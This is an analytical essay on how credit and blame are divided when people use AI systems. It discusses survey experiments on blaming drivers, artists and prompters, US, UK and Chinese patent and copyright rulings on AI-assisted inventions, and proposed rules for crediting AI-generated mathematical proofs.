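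One rule could explain both cases, even though they seem to show that credit and blame follow different rules. We might blame people to the extent that they fall short of what others could reasonably expect, and praise them to the extent that they exceed it. Someone who does nothing can easily fall short of expectations but will rarely exceed them. Even famous lucky discoveries fit this rule. Alexander Fleming left some culture plates out when he went on vacation in 1928, and came back to find that mold had killed the bacteria on one of them. People admire him for recognizing that this mattered, not for leaving the plates out.

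The reply is convincing, but it has an awkward consequence for prompters. Expectations change as models improve, so prompters can get less praise for a success and more blame for a failure. Ten years ago, anyone who solved Conitzer's problem would have done far more than others could expect. Now that researchers routinely try open problems on a model, entering one is closer to ordinary practice. Checking has become easier too, so readers can expect more of it. A prompter who publishes a false proof without running an easy, available check falls further short of expectations than someone who made the same mistake before such checks existed.

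### Verdicts and shares

A criminal court separately finds each defendant guilty or not guilty, depending on whether prosecutors have proved every part of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt. Credit seems to work more like comparative fault in a civil case, because people can say that one person contributed most of a proof and another a little.

But criminal courts also recognize degrees of guilt through the choice of offense and the sentence, as when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. And credit is sometimes all or nothing. A name is either on a paper or not, and at most three people can share a Nobel Prize in physics.

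Civil law has thresholds too. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, give the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1 percent at fault, while one defendant is 1 percent at fault and another 98 percent. Under comparative negligence, the victim can recover $99,000. Under *contributory negligence*, an older rule, the victim gets nothing, because any fault defeats the claim. If each defendant owes only a proportionate share, the first owes $1,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from the first defendant, which matters if the second has no money.

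Authorship works like the rules that have a threshold. Someone whose contribution falls just short of "substantial" is thanked in the acknowledgments, while someone who contributed slightly more gets the same kind of author credit as a person who did much of the work. So the contrast between verdicts and shares comes mostly from how institutions choose to record their decisions. A journal could describe contributions in more detail without changing what anyone deserves.

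The burden of proof is a stronger reason to treat credit and blame differently. Criminal courts acquit when there is reasonable doubt because they would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Credit has no obvious equivalent, since it's unfair to leave out someone who had the key idea and also unfair to competitors to include someone who contributed nothing. When the evidence is unclear, as it is for Elkies and Klagsbrun's part in the new elliptic curves, it's better to report the uncertainty than to say nothing.

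### When nobody qualifies

Punishment is supposed to deter people from causing harm, and compensation is for those who have been harmed. Credit rewards people for their discoveries and records how they made them. Since the three have such different purposes, there is no obvious reason why one rule should suit them all.

Credit and blame serve overlapping purposes. The prospect of credit encourages research, much as the prospect of punishment discourages recklessness. Misplaced credit has victims, such as a job candidate who loses to someone credited with a theorem that a machine produced. A conviction, like credit, puts on record what happened and who was responsible.

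Even so, there is a good reason to treat the two gaps differently. A person injured in a crash has medical bills whether or not anyone was at fault. Somebody has to pay them, so legislators can sensibly make a company pay even if it took every precaution. Matthias points out that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. A theorem without a discoverer creates no such bills, and its benefits are already spread widely because anyone can use it.

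Giving somebody credit just to fill an achievement gap would mean praising a person who hasn't earned it. Gowers's suggestion that theorems might belong to nobody, like most stars, is therefore a reasonable answer. It would be much harder to accept that nobody is to blame for a death.

If nobody is given credit for a discovery, people might have less reason to set models to work on hard problems. There was little danger of that in 2026, when OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem after hearing a rumor. People who pose new questions or explain what the models have found are more likely to need encouragement, and they can earn credit for that work without being called discoverers.

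### How people blame drivers and machines

Psychologists have tested how ordinary people divide blame between humans and machines, and some of the best evidence concerns cars. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) described an imaginary car with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. Either could be a human or a machine. In the case most like Tempe, the main driver stayed on course toward a pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve. American participants rated, on 100-point scales, how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death.

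In the first experiment, 786 people rated human drivers about 17 points higher for blame than machines that had made the same mistake. The second experiment found almost the same gap among 382 people who read about cars with one human and one machine driver. In the first experiment, a machine that was the main driver also received less blame when its backup was human (57 points) than when its backup was another machine (68 points), although it had behaved identically.

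The result was different when only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the car would otherwise have missed. That driver's rating was about 60 points higher than the other's, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. So people were willing to blame a machine when its human partner had done nothing wrong.

Awad and colleagues collected the data for these experiments before the Tempe crash, so news about Vasquez's phone can't explain the results. When they later presented similar cases as newspaper articles, the gap was about 11 points among 375 online participants, but only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The researchers worry that juries will be too lenient toward carmakers when both drivers err. The 2.6-point gap only weakly supports that prediction, and the Miami jury that imposed $200 million in punitive damages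 on Tesla was not lenient, although it assigned twice as much fault to the driver as to the company.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), participants put most of the blame on the driver of a partly automated car, even though they recognized that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. This is close to the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

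Nguyen and colleagues studied whom people blame when told they can't blame the machine. They asked 199 American mock jurors to each consider two of four cases involving generative AI. In one case, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and the victim paid without checking. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent assigned some fault to the AI.

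The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Jurors often moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. The range is too wide to measure the effect precisely, but it suggests that people who can no longer blame the AI won't automatically blame the company behind it. When jurors assign some of that fault to the victim, the victim receives less compensation, or none under the strictest rules.

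Finally, jurors learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the amounts. They rarely changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold. When they did, they gave new arguments about the facts and didn't mention the money. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow rule of joint and several liability for people and companies that use or deploy generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims lose less when jurors misplace the blame.

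Another 2026 study, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, better matches the difference between choosing a goal and choosing a method. In one version, an AI tells a person to make money, and the person independently decides to hack into bank accounts. When one side set the goal and the other chose to hack, participants assigned more blame and causal responsibility to the hacker, whether human or AI. Credit for discoveries has traditionally worked similarly. If people judged proofs as they judged these crimes, they would give most of the credit to the model and relatively little to prompters who supplied only the goal.

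### How people credit artists and writers

Experiments on credit have mostly concerned art and writing. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) begins with *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that sold at Christie's in 2018 for $432,500. The French collective Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the image. It had apparently made light changes to code that a 19-year-old, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Obvious received all the money, with nothing going to Barrat or the researchers who had invented the underlying method.

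Participants read about a similar artwork and divided responsibility among four human roles and the AI. An artist trained the algorithm, a curator picked the final image, a technologist wrote the learning algorithm, and a crowd of people made the pictures it learned from. In some versions the work sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine. People held the artist most responsible, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd. They ranked the four in the same order when dividing $400,000 in awards or fines. In this setting, people seem to have used much the same ranking for credit and blame.

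The second experiment, with about 320 people, tested whether wording affects who gets credit. Some participants read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. Those who read the second description assigned less responsibility to the human artist and more to the technologist. The test statistics imply that each of these differences was a little over a third of a standard deviation, and that the differences in the money assigned to each person were larger, at about half a standard deviation.

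OpenAI attributed its ten results of August 2026 to its own system. If readers of mathematics respond as Epstein and colleagues' participants did, that wording may give more credit to the company's engineers, who correspond to the study's technologist, and prompters would lose credit.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested the asymmetry most directly. In 2023 they surveyed 1,802 people: 448 in Britain, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. Each participant read one version of a story in which Robin writes a blog post by hand, or generates it with either a standard language model or one trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Robin skims the post and publishes it, and it either helps many people or spreads harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

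The table compares a standard model with writing by hand. The numbers in parentheses are Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the results for posts written by hand.

| Country | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.7 points lower (0.96) | 5.5 points higher (0.33), not significant |
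| Britain | 18.5 points lower (0.74) | 11.4 points higher (0.67) |
| China | 11.8 points lower (0.59) | 3.1 points lower (0.20), not significant |

Using a standard model clearly reduced Robin's credit, but Robin was blamed for carelessness about as much as before, or more in Britain. One American participant explained the blame by saying, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Participants in every country also gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one. But Earp and colleagues caution against relying on that comparison, because 70 points of blame may not be equivalent to 70 points of credit.

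The personalized model restored most of the lost credit. In the three countries with complete results, Robin did not get significantly less credit for using it than for writing by hand. Participants explained that the post drew on Robin's own earlier work. This suggests that people give credit for effort put into a tool before anyone uses it. The closest equivalents in research are Turturean, who built his own harness, and the MIT team that trained its own model to search for antibiotics.

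### People who own robots

*The Double Standard of Ownership* (Washington and Friedman, 2025) reports three experiments, with 746 Americans, that tested whether people treat the owners of robots and pets similarly. In one experiment, with 179 participants, a man's robot attacks an intruder in his backyard, who is either a criminal or an elderly neighbor with dementia. On seven-point scales, participants blamed the owner about one point more than the robot when it attacked the neighbor, but praised him 0.7 points less than the robot when it attacked the criminal. The results for dog owners were similar.

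Most of the change was in how people judged the robot, although the pattern looks like the philosophers' asymmetry. Participants praised the robot 2.2 points more than they blamed it, while their praise and blame of the owner did not differ reliably. The pattern therefore came more from people praising the robot, which they were reluctant to blame, than from their withholding praise from the owner.

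The pattern disappeared when the attacker was an employee. A human security guard got more praise than his employer for a good outcome and more blame for a bad one. If people come to see an AI model as something like a hired mathematician, the prompter may get less praise and less blame than the model.

Prompters may assign credit and blame differently from bystanders. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), students who could use ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for wrong ones. Asking them to reflect on their own thinking reduced this tendency. The tendency is the reverse of the asymmetry, and it gives readers another reason to want a transcript when a prompter describes how much steering a proof needed.

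People also object when someone hides where a work came from. *Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) reports five experiments in which 1,705 participants judged a poet for entering someone else's poem in a contest without giving credit. In the first three, participants condemned copying from a little-known poetry blog most and saw little difference between copying from ChatGPT and from a friend. ChatGPT has no reputation to lose, so concern for the original author can't fully explain that similarity. Mongardi's comparison between prompting and buying a paper may therefore have some popular appeal, at least when the prompter conceals what the model did.

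### If most people agree

People's judgments match the asymmetry fairly well when someone uses a standard model, does very little, and then publishes carelessly. The match is weaker elsewhere. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI, which goes beyond the claim that AI leaves blame unchanged. In the art experiments, the ranking was the same for credit and blame, and robot owners received similar amounts of praise and blame. None of these experiments involved a difficult proof or mathematicians judging a colleague who had spent days directing a model.

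A closer match still wouldn't show that the asymmetry is fair. Epstein and colleagues say they are reporting what people think about accountability, not how anyone should assign it. In their results, calling the same kind of system an agent instead of a tool moved credit from one person to another, even though the wording can't change who did the work. Similarly, the participants who blamed drivers for crashes the drivers could hardly avoid may have been unfair.

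Agreement between philosophers and the public is also weaker evidence for the asymmetry between blame and credit than it seems, because both groups may be repeating the same assumption. Porsdam Mann and colleagues based their argument on traditional views of blame and credit, which ordinary people have absorbed too. A better argument for the asymmetry is that negligence is a failure to take care that others were entitled to expect, while a person who contributes almost nothing hasn't exceeded anyone's expectations.

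People's opinions do help predict how they will behave. Earp and colleagues warn that the asymmetry could discourage people from using AI or from admitting that they did. In their experiment, participants gave Robin 12 to 25 fewer points of credit for using a standard model. Journals that require disclosure are asking honest prompters to accept that loss, while less honest ones can avoid it by keeping quiet. Prompters who did contribute can limit the loss by showing their work, because participants gave Robin much more credit when they learned that the model had been built on Robin's own writing.

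## How do patent and copyright law treat a person who prompts?

A patent application must name an inventor, and a copyright belongs first to an author. Officials and judges so already have to decide whether someone who used a machine to make something counts as its inventor or author. In the United States, a person who gives an AI system only a goal probably doesn't, though a Chinese court has recognized someone as the author of an image they generated with prompts.

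### The mental part of an invention

US patent law treats whoever *conceived* an invention as its inventor. The leading definition of conception comes from *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. Conceiving an invention means forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention." The idea must be a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan, and clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. Lawyers call carrying it out *reduction to practice*, and people who only do that for someone else's idea are not inventors.

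The case concerned AZT, an early treatment for HIV. Chemists already knew the compound's structure and how to make it. In late 1984 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome found that AZT worked against two mouse viruses, and by February 6, 1985, it had drafted a patent application for using AZT to treat people with HIV. But the company had not tested AZT against HIV. It sent a sample under a code name to the National Institutes of Health, where government scientists had developed a test that used live HIV. They reported on February 20 that the compound worked.

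Two generic drug makers later argued that the government scientists were co-inventors, because nobody had known that AZT would work until they tested it. The court rejected this argument for five of the six patents. It held that inventors don't need to know that their idea will work, and that the government scientists had used considerable skill to confirm an idea the company's five named inventors already had. It sent the sixth patent, on using AZT to raise patients' counts of certain immune cells, back to the trial court.

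Because conception happens in the mind, courts also require evidence from the time it happened. The draft application provided that evidence in this case, and a saved transcript might do so for a prompter.

Suppose a microbiologist writes that doctors need a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme in a drug-resistant bacterium. A reader pastes the sentence into a general-purpose AI model and adds "Design one." The model returns the structure of a new molecule and a recipe for it, and a laboratory makes the molecule and finds that it works.

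To conceive a new chemical under US law, a person must know both its structure and a way to make it. The microbiologist who posed the problem had only a goal, and the prompter had only the same goal when he sent the request. The developer's engineers may never have thought about the enzyme. The laboratory reduced the molecule to practice, but that doesn't count as conception. If the prompter had worked out most of the molecule himself and asked the model only how to improve one part, he would have a much better claim.

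The prompter's best reply is that he conceived the molecule when he read the answer. From then on he had a definite idea of it, and no other person had thought of it first. The main question patent law leaves open about prompters is whether reading an answer can count as conceiving the invention.

### The inventor Thaler wanted to name

Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, avoided that question by refusing to call himself the inventor. He filed patent applications for a light beacon that flashes to attract attention and a beverage container based on fractal geometry. According to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), he named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the only inventor and said that neither he nor anyone else met the usual test.

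The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused the applications in 2020. The Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), holding that an inventor must be a human being. The patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual," which in American statutes ordinarily means a human being. The court did not decide what happens when people invent something with an AI system's help.

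In Britain, Thaler also argued that he had a right to the patents because he owned the machine, much as a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). The justices held that this ownership rule applies to physical property, which an invention is not, and that a machine cannot be an inventor whose rights pass to its owner. They left open whether the law *should* allow patents on what machines invent.

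According to Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors*, the British justices indicated that the outcome of Thaler's case might have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as his tool. Thaler may therefore have lost two patents because he declined credit that a less scrupulous applicant would have taken.

### What changed in November 2025

The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) addressed the people the DABUS cases had left out. The office borrowed a test that courts use when several people claim to have invented something together. Under these *Pannu* factors, which take their name from a 1998 case, each person must:

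1. Contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention.
2. Make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention.
3. Do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Strictly speaking, the second and third factors make sense only if there is someone else to compare the person with. But the USPTO applied all three to one person working with an AI system, almost as if the system were a human partner.

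The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew the earlier document completely. The office reasoned that an AI system can't be a joint inventor, so when only one person is involved there is no joint invention to analyze. That person must pass the ordinary conception test. The USPTO also dropped its advice about particular kinds of contribution:

| Situation | February 2024 | November 2025 |
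|---|---|---|
| AI named as inventor | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| One person using AI | Must contribute significantly to every claim, under the *Pannu* factors | Must have conceived the invention |
| Several people using AI | *Pannu* factors for each person | Same |
| Giving an AI a problem | May not be enough, but a carefully constructed prompt could be | No specific advice |
| Recognizing that an output is useful | Not necessarily enough | No specific advice, except on plants |
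| Building or training an AI for a specific problem | Could be enough | No specific advice |
| Owning or overseeing an AI | Not enough alone | No specific advice |

As written, the new test looks harder to meet for someone working alone with a model. In 2024, a person could qualify as an inventor by making a significant contribution, such as thinking of an important part of a molecule. Now the person must have had the whole claimed invention in mind. But the USPTO also compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and accepts that they may "generate ideas" while remaining tools. A sympathetic examiner could decide that the prompter had completed the conception by understanding ideas the model supplied.

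Patent lawyers expect examiners to be sympathetic. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administration, since the court decisions behind it are the same. They think the office wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, call it "a significant policy shift." Both descriptions can be right, because examiners decide most applications without a court, so a change in their habits matters even if the law stays the same.

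The USPTO's rule for plants is a reason to doubt that reading an AI's answer is enough to make someone an inventor. To patent a new variety, a person must have helped create it and recognized what was special about it, and the office applies this rule to varieties that people develop with AI. If courts reasoned the same way about chemicals, someone who wrote a one-line prompt and then only recognized that the molecule was good would not qualify as its inventor.

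However, an inventor may learn from others. The USPTO quotes a Supreme Court decision from the 1850s, which held that taking advice from scientists while developing the telegraph did not diminish Samuel Morse's merits as an inventor. But Morse combined what he learned into an invention of his own, and a prompter who receives the finished molecule has no such work left to do.

The 2024 guidance no longer applies, but it is more useful than its replacement for deciding whether developers count as inventors. The USPTO distinguished people who train a system to solve a specific problem from people who merely own or oversee one. On that view, the MIT scientists who trained a model to find antibiotics against MRSA could have a claim to inventorship based partly on the training, while engineers who built a general-purpose model would usually have none. A patent examiner would not accept Bubeck's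 argument that OpenAI's whole staff deserved the credit for the unit distance result.

A company can't solve the problem by putting its own name down, as OpenAI did on that paper, because only humans can be inventors. But it can own the patent, as Burroughs Wellcome owned the AZT patents, which each named the five inventors. This is sensible when the company has paid for everything, since it gets the money without taking its employees' credit.

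### Who controls the picture?

Copyright officials instead ask who determined the words, lines or sounds, because copyright protects how someone expresses an idea and not the idea itself. Cohen Ganot's proposal to base scientific credit on control starts from this part of the law.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) quotes two reasons: prompts mostly convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and users don't control how the system turns those ideas into a finished work.

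Revising a prompt, however often, doesn't help a user claim copyright in the output. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Copyright Office's view that the result still shows "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation." Copyright can cover what the user adds, such as their own drawing if it remains visible in the output, or a creative arrangement or alteration of the generated material. The office has registered hundreds of works on this basis, and it may reconsider its view of prompts if users gain more control over the output.

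Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The D.C. Circuit held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that US copyright law requires a human author. This was not a ruling against prompters, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, without giving a reason (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

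Thaler eventually argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The appeals court refused to consider the argument because he had already told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously. He also told lawyers writing for Mondaq, a legal news site, that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. The case therefore settles little about someone who prompts an AI and edits its output. The judges noted that the human author of an AI-assisted work could be the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI.

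The judges also listed nationalities, signatures and "mentes reae," the plural of the criminal-law term *mens rea*, among the things that the Copyright Act assumes authors have and that machines lack. The term referred to the rule that joint authors must intend to combine their work, not to guilt. The judges did not treat any single item on the list as essential. Married women in the nineteenth century, for instance, could be authors even when they could not own their copyrights.

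In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court was more generous to a prompter. The plaintiff, identified only as Li, had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman at dusk and posted it online. The defendant, Liu, used it to illustrate a poem. According to the judgment, Li chose a model and an add-on for it, described the subject, lighting and style, and listed features to avoid. Li then adjusted the settings and generated four images in turn, changing the weight of the add-on, then a random number, and finally the wording of the prompt. Liu used the fourth image.

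The court held that Li was the author. It found originality in how Li chose and arranged the prompts and settings and refined the image, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* (2024). Li had asked for 5,000 yuan. SpicyIP's *AI and Copyright* (2023) reports that the court ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, then about $70.

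The details of Li's work support both sides. Li learned by experiment that a square format tended to produce a close-up of a face and a tall format a full-length figure. Someone who can predict the effect of a setting controls the picture, at least in part. But Li also changed the random number from 2692150200 to 2692150199, and nobody could have predicted the effect. Keeping the result of such a change is closer to the "acceptance" that the US Copyright Office describes. Li had also copied most of the list of unwanted features from an online forum.

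The same distinction applies to mathematicians. One might redirect a model for a stated reason while another reruns it until a proof appears, and both might report that they had "worked with the model for several rounds."

### Why a theorem is different

These rules can guide discovery credit only by analogy, because nobody can patent or copyright a theorem. Patent law excludes mathematical truths as abstract ideas, although someone might patent a device that applies one. Copyright covers the wording of a proof but not the reasoning. For example, Blanc and colleagues can stop people from copying their exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, but anyone may explain the same argument in other words.

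The analogy also depends on whether the invention is the statement of a theorem or its proof. It makes more sense to treat the proof as the invention, and a person who states a conjecture hasn't conceived its proof. In the AZT case, the people who had the idea before anyone knew it was right got the credit, and the scientists who confirmed it got none. If the statement is the invention, this seems to favor problem posers over everyone else, since proving a conjecture confirms it. But an idea is complete only if ordinary skill is enough to carry it out. A brief test confirmed that AZT worked on HIV, while specialists failed for more than a decade to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

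There is also less reason to be strict about credit than about patents. A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application, so granting one to the wrong person does a lot of harm. A mathematician who gets too much credit can't stop anybody from using the theorem. And mathematicians can describe a mixed contribution in a sentence, but a patent application has no place to record that a model supplied the structure and a person chose the enzyme.

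Even so, the conception test helps assign credit for proofs, because it depends on what the person had in mind before the model answered. Someone who had only the conjecture was in the same position as everyone else who had read it.

### An invention without an inventor

If nobody in the chemical example conceived the molecule, the invention has no inventor. The USPTO recognized this possibility in 2024, when it warned that an application can't be corrected by naming a new inventor if no person contributed significantly. The 2025 guidance doesn't discuss this case, but the conception test leads to the same result if reading the AI's answer doesn't count as conception. No one could validly patent the molecule, and once its structure was public, anyone could make it unless another patent prevented it.

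Patent law has a counterpart to the responsibility gap in criminal law, because both depend on a particular person's state of mind. When a machine made the important choice, a patent examiner may find nobody who had the complete idea, just as a prosecutor may find nobody who was reckless or negligent, so that no one can be convicted for the crash.

Invention, however, has a stricter mental requirement than criminal negligence. A person can be criminally negligent by failing to notice a risk, but inventing something requires recognizing what one has made. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO cited a court decision that an "unrecognized accidental creation" is not conception. This fits the credit-blame asymmetry that Porsdam Mann and colleagues described.

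The gap in patent law is also easier to hide than the gap in criminal law. The USPTO presumes that the inventors named on an application are the real ones, and a person who wrote a one-line prompt has good reason to name himself. Courts, by contrast, presume that a defendant is innocent, and people have no incentive to expose themselves to a homicide charge. An invention without an inventor will therefore often pass as an ordinary invention, at least until a competitor has enough money at stake to challenge it, as the generic drug makers did over AZT.

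Less harm is done when nobody owns an invention than when nobody is criminally responsible for a fatal crash. If nobody owns a new drug molecule, patients may get it more cheaply, and the judges in Thaler's copyright case pointed out that machines don't need economic incentives to create. But people do need incentives to turn the molecule into an approved drug. Testing it on patients can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company may not spend that much if competitors can copy the drug as soon as regulators approve it.

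Legislators can deal with this without pretending that someone invented the molecule. US drug law already protects the company that gets a new active ingredient approved by delaying generic versions, generally for five years, whether or not there is a patent. Britain's new rules for self-driving cars similarly give a company duties after a crash without requiring anyone to find a guilty driver.

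## How would the proposed rules divide the credit for one proof?

Mathematicians have no patent office to decide who found a theorem, but in the second half of 2026 several of them proposed rules for universities, journals, prize committees and AI companies. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) list nine principles in *AI and Mathematical Research*, including that authorship and recognition "must be rethought." Thom had recent experience of the problem because one of OpenAI's August 2026 results used an idea from a paper he had co-written. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October agreed that academic incentives have to change, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

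Other proposals are specific enough to apply to the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, which Turturean obtained by running a non-public Anthropic model in his own harness.

### Subtracting what AI can do

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), by Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, makes the most drastic proposal. Evaluators would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The authors would get credit for what is left, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organizing a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics.

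Suppose a paper contains a new definition, a survey of earlier work and ten pages of calculation. If a model could have written the survey and done the calculation, the author gets credit only for the definition, and only if a model wouldn't have come up with that too. It makes no difference whether the author used a model for the calculation or spent six months on it.

Guo compares AI tools to high-speed rail, which carries people a long way, though they still have to choose the destination and get to the right station. The comparison is about what the passenger deserves credit for, whereas Michael Harris used his own train ride to argue that the machine deserves no credit.

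This rule has an advantage over rules that depend on honesty. Guo argues that nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from a paper's style, so evaluators should hold every paper to the same standard. Mathematicians would then gain nothing by concealing a model's help, and they would no longer face the penalty for admitting it that Earp and colleagues warned about.

The difficulty is knowing what standard AI tools can reproduce. A model might find a proof once in a hundred attempts, or only with thousands of dollars of computing. Once a proof is online, a newer model may reproduce it because it was in the training data. Evaluators would need to agree on a date and a budget, and to use a model trained before the proof appeared.

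The date of a proof matters because expectations are changing fast. In November 2026 Yupan Liu posted a result, found with AI's help, about a quantum computer that exchanges messages with a skeptical checker to try to convince it that a claim is true. Liu proved that two messages are as powerful as three, or as any reasonable number. Aaronson writes that as recently as 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory, but that he now had to remind himself it had happened. If someone had proved it by hand in 2025, the credit they received from a hiring committee in 2027 would depend on which year's tools the committee had in mind.

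Turturean's proof raises another problem, because most people can't use the model he used. If "standard" tools are the ones anyone can get, evaluators can't subtract the proof unless a public model could have found it. But Guo wants to credit only indispensable human input, and the proof's central inequality came from the model. Evaluators therefore can't subtract the inequality or credit it to a person. Leaving it uncredited is probably right, but subtraction alone doesn't justify doing so.

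### Saying who did what

Many scientific journals ask authors to describe their contributions using CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that includes conceptualization, software, resources, validation and writing the original draft. Turturean would presumably appear under software, validation and editing. But the list suits laboratory science better than pure mathematics, and it has no role for finding a proof. He would also have to explain, in a separate statement about AI, that the model wrote the first draft of his paper.

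A list of roles doesn't show how much each contribution mattered, either. Turturean would appear under "software" whether his harness supplied a key part of the strategy or only restarted the model.

To find out how many mathematicians write statements about AI, De Bie (*On AI statements in mathematics papers*, 2026) looked at new papers on arXiv, the site where mathematicians post their work before publication. He opened every submission from September 14 to 18, 2026, in two fields he follows, classical analysis and representation theory. The 152 papers had about 300 authors.

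| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 (56%) |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 (4%) |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 (5%) |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 (35%) |

About a third of the papers report using AI for the mathematics itself. De Bie thinks this is probably an underestimate. If the statements are accurate, the true share could be between 35 percent (if none of the 85 papers with no statement about AI use involved such use) and 91 percent (if all of them did).

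De Bie emailed each paper's authors, without using AI to write the emails, and asked them to add a statement or suggested improvements to the one they had. He received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, and an arXiv editor promised to look into the matter further. One person said that AI had found a link they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Some refused to say which model they had used.

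Guo has some sympathy with people who won't name a model. Guo thinks a public statement should describe what the tools did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, without advertising a product, and that exact technical details can go in a separate record. De Bie wants authors to state which model they used, which section, theorem or lemma it helped with, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review.

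De Bie's version is more useful for dividing credit, because "AI proved Lemma 3" means something different when the author used a free chatbot than when the author had an unreleased model running on a company's machines. He would also have authors disclose any money from AI companies and any priority access to their models, which would cover Turturean's advantage over mathematicians who had to wait.

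Springer told a journal's editorial board, on which De Bie serves, that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

### When nobody understands the proof

A statement by the author is of limited use if the author doesn't understand the proof. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has tried to say what an AI company should do in that case. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. They are unpaid and cannot make decisions at any company. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

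The group surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published its advice on September 29. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the usual customs still apply to any paper that a responsible mathematician fully understands. That person should post the paper, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands the paper yet, the company has more to do:

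- Search the literature and cite the papers that introduced related ideas, even if the model found those ideas independently.
- Have a model write a readable version of the proof, and have the proof formalized as far as possible.
- Publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
- Explain how it came to use AI on that particular problem.
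- Help pay for the work of understanding the result, with existing nonprofits deciding who gets the money.

A company that releases many results at once should also report how many problems of similar difficulty its models tried and failed to solve, because that number is evidence of how much the prompter contributed. Choosing the solved problem may have taken good judgment if the prompter tried only three, but a prompter who tried 300 problems to get one solved hardly chose it.

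The advice that applies to the Aaronson-Ambainis proof depends on how well Turturean understood the proof when his company announced it. Other people clearly understood it once Blanc and colleagues had written their exposition. The exposition was unpaid work of the kind the advisory group thinks companies should support, though it isn't obvious whether Physical Superintelligence, which ran the model, or Anthropic, which trained it, should have paid.

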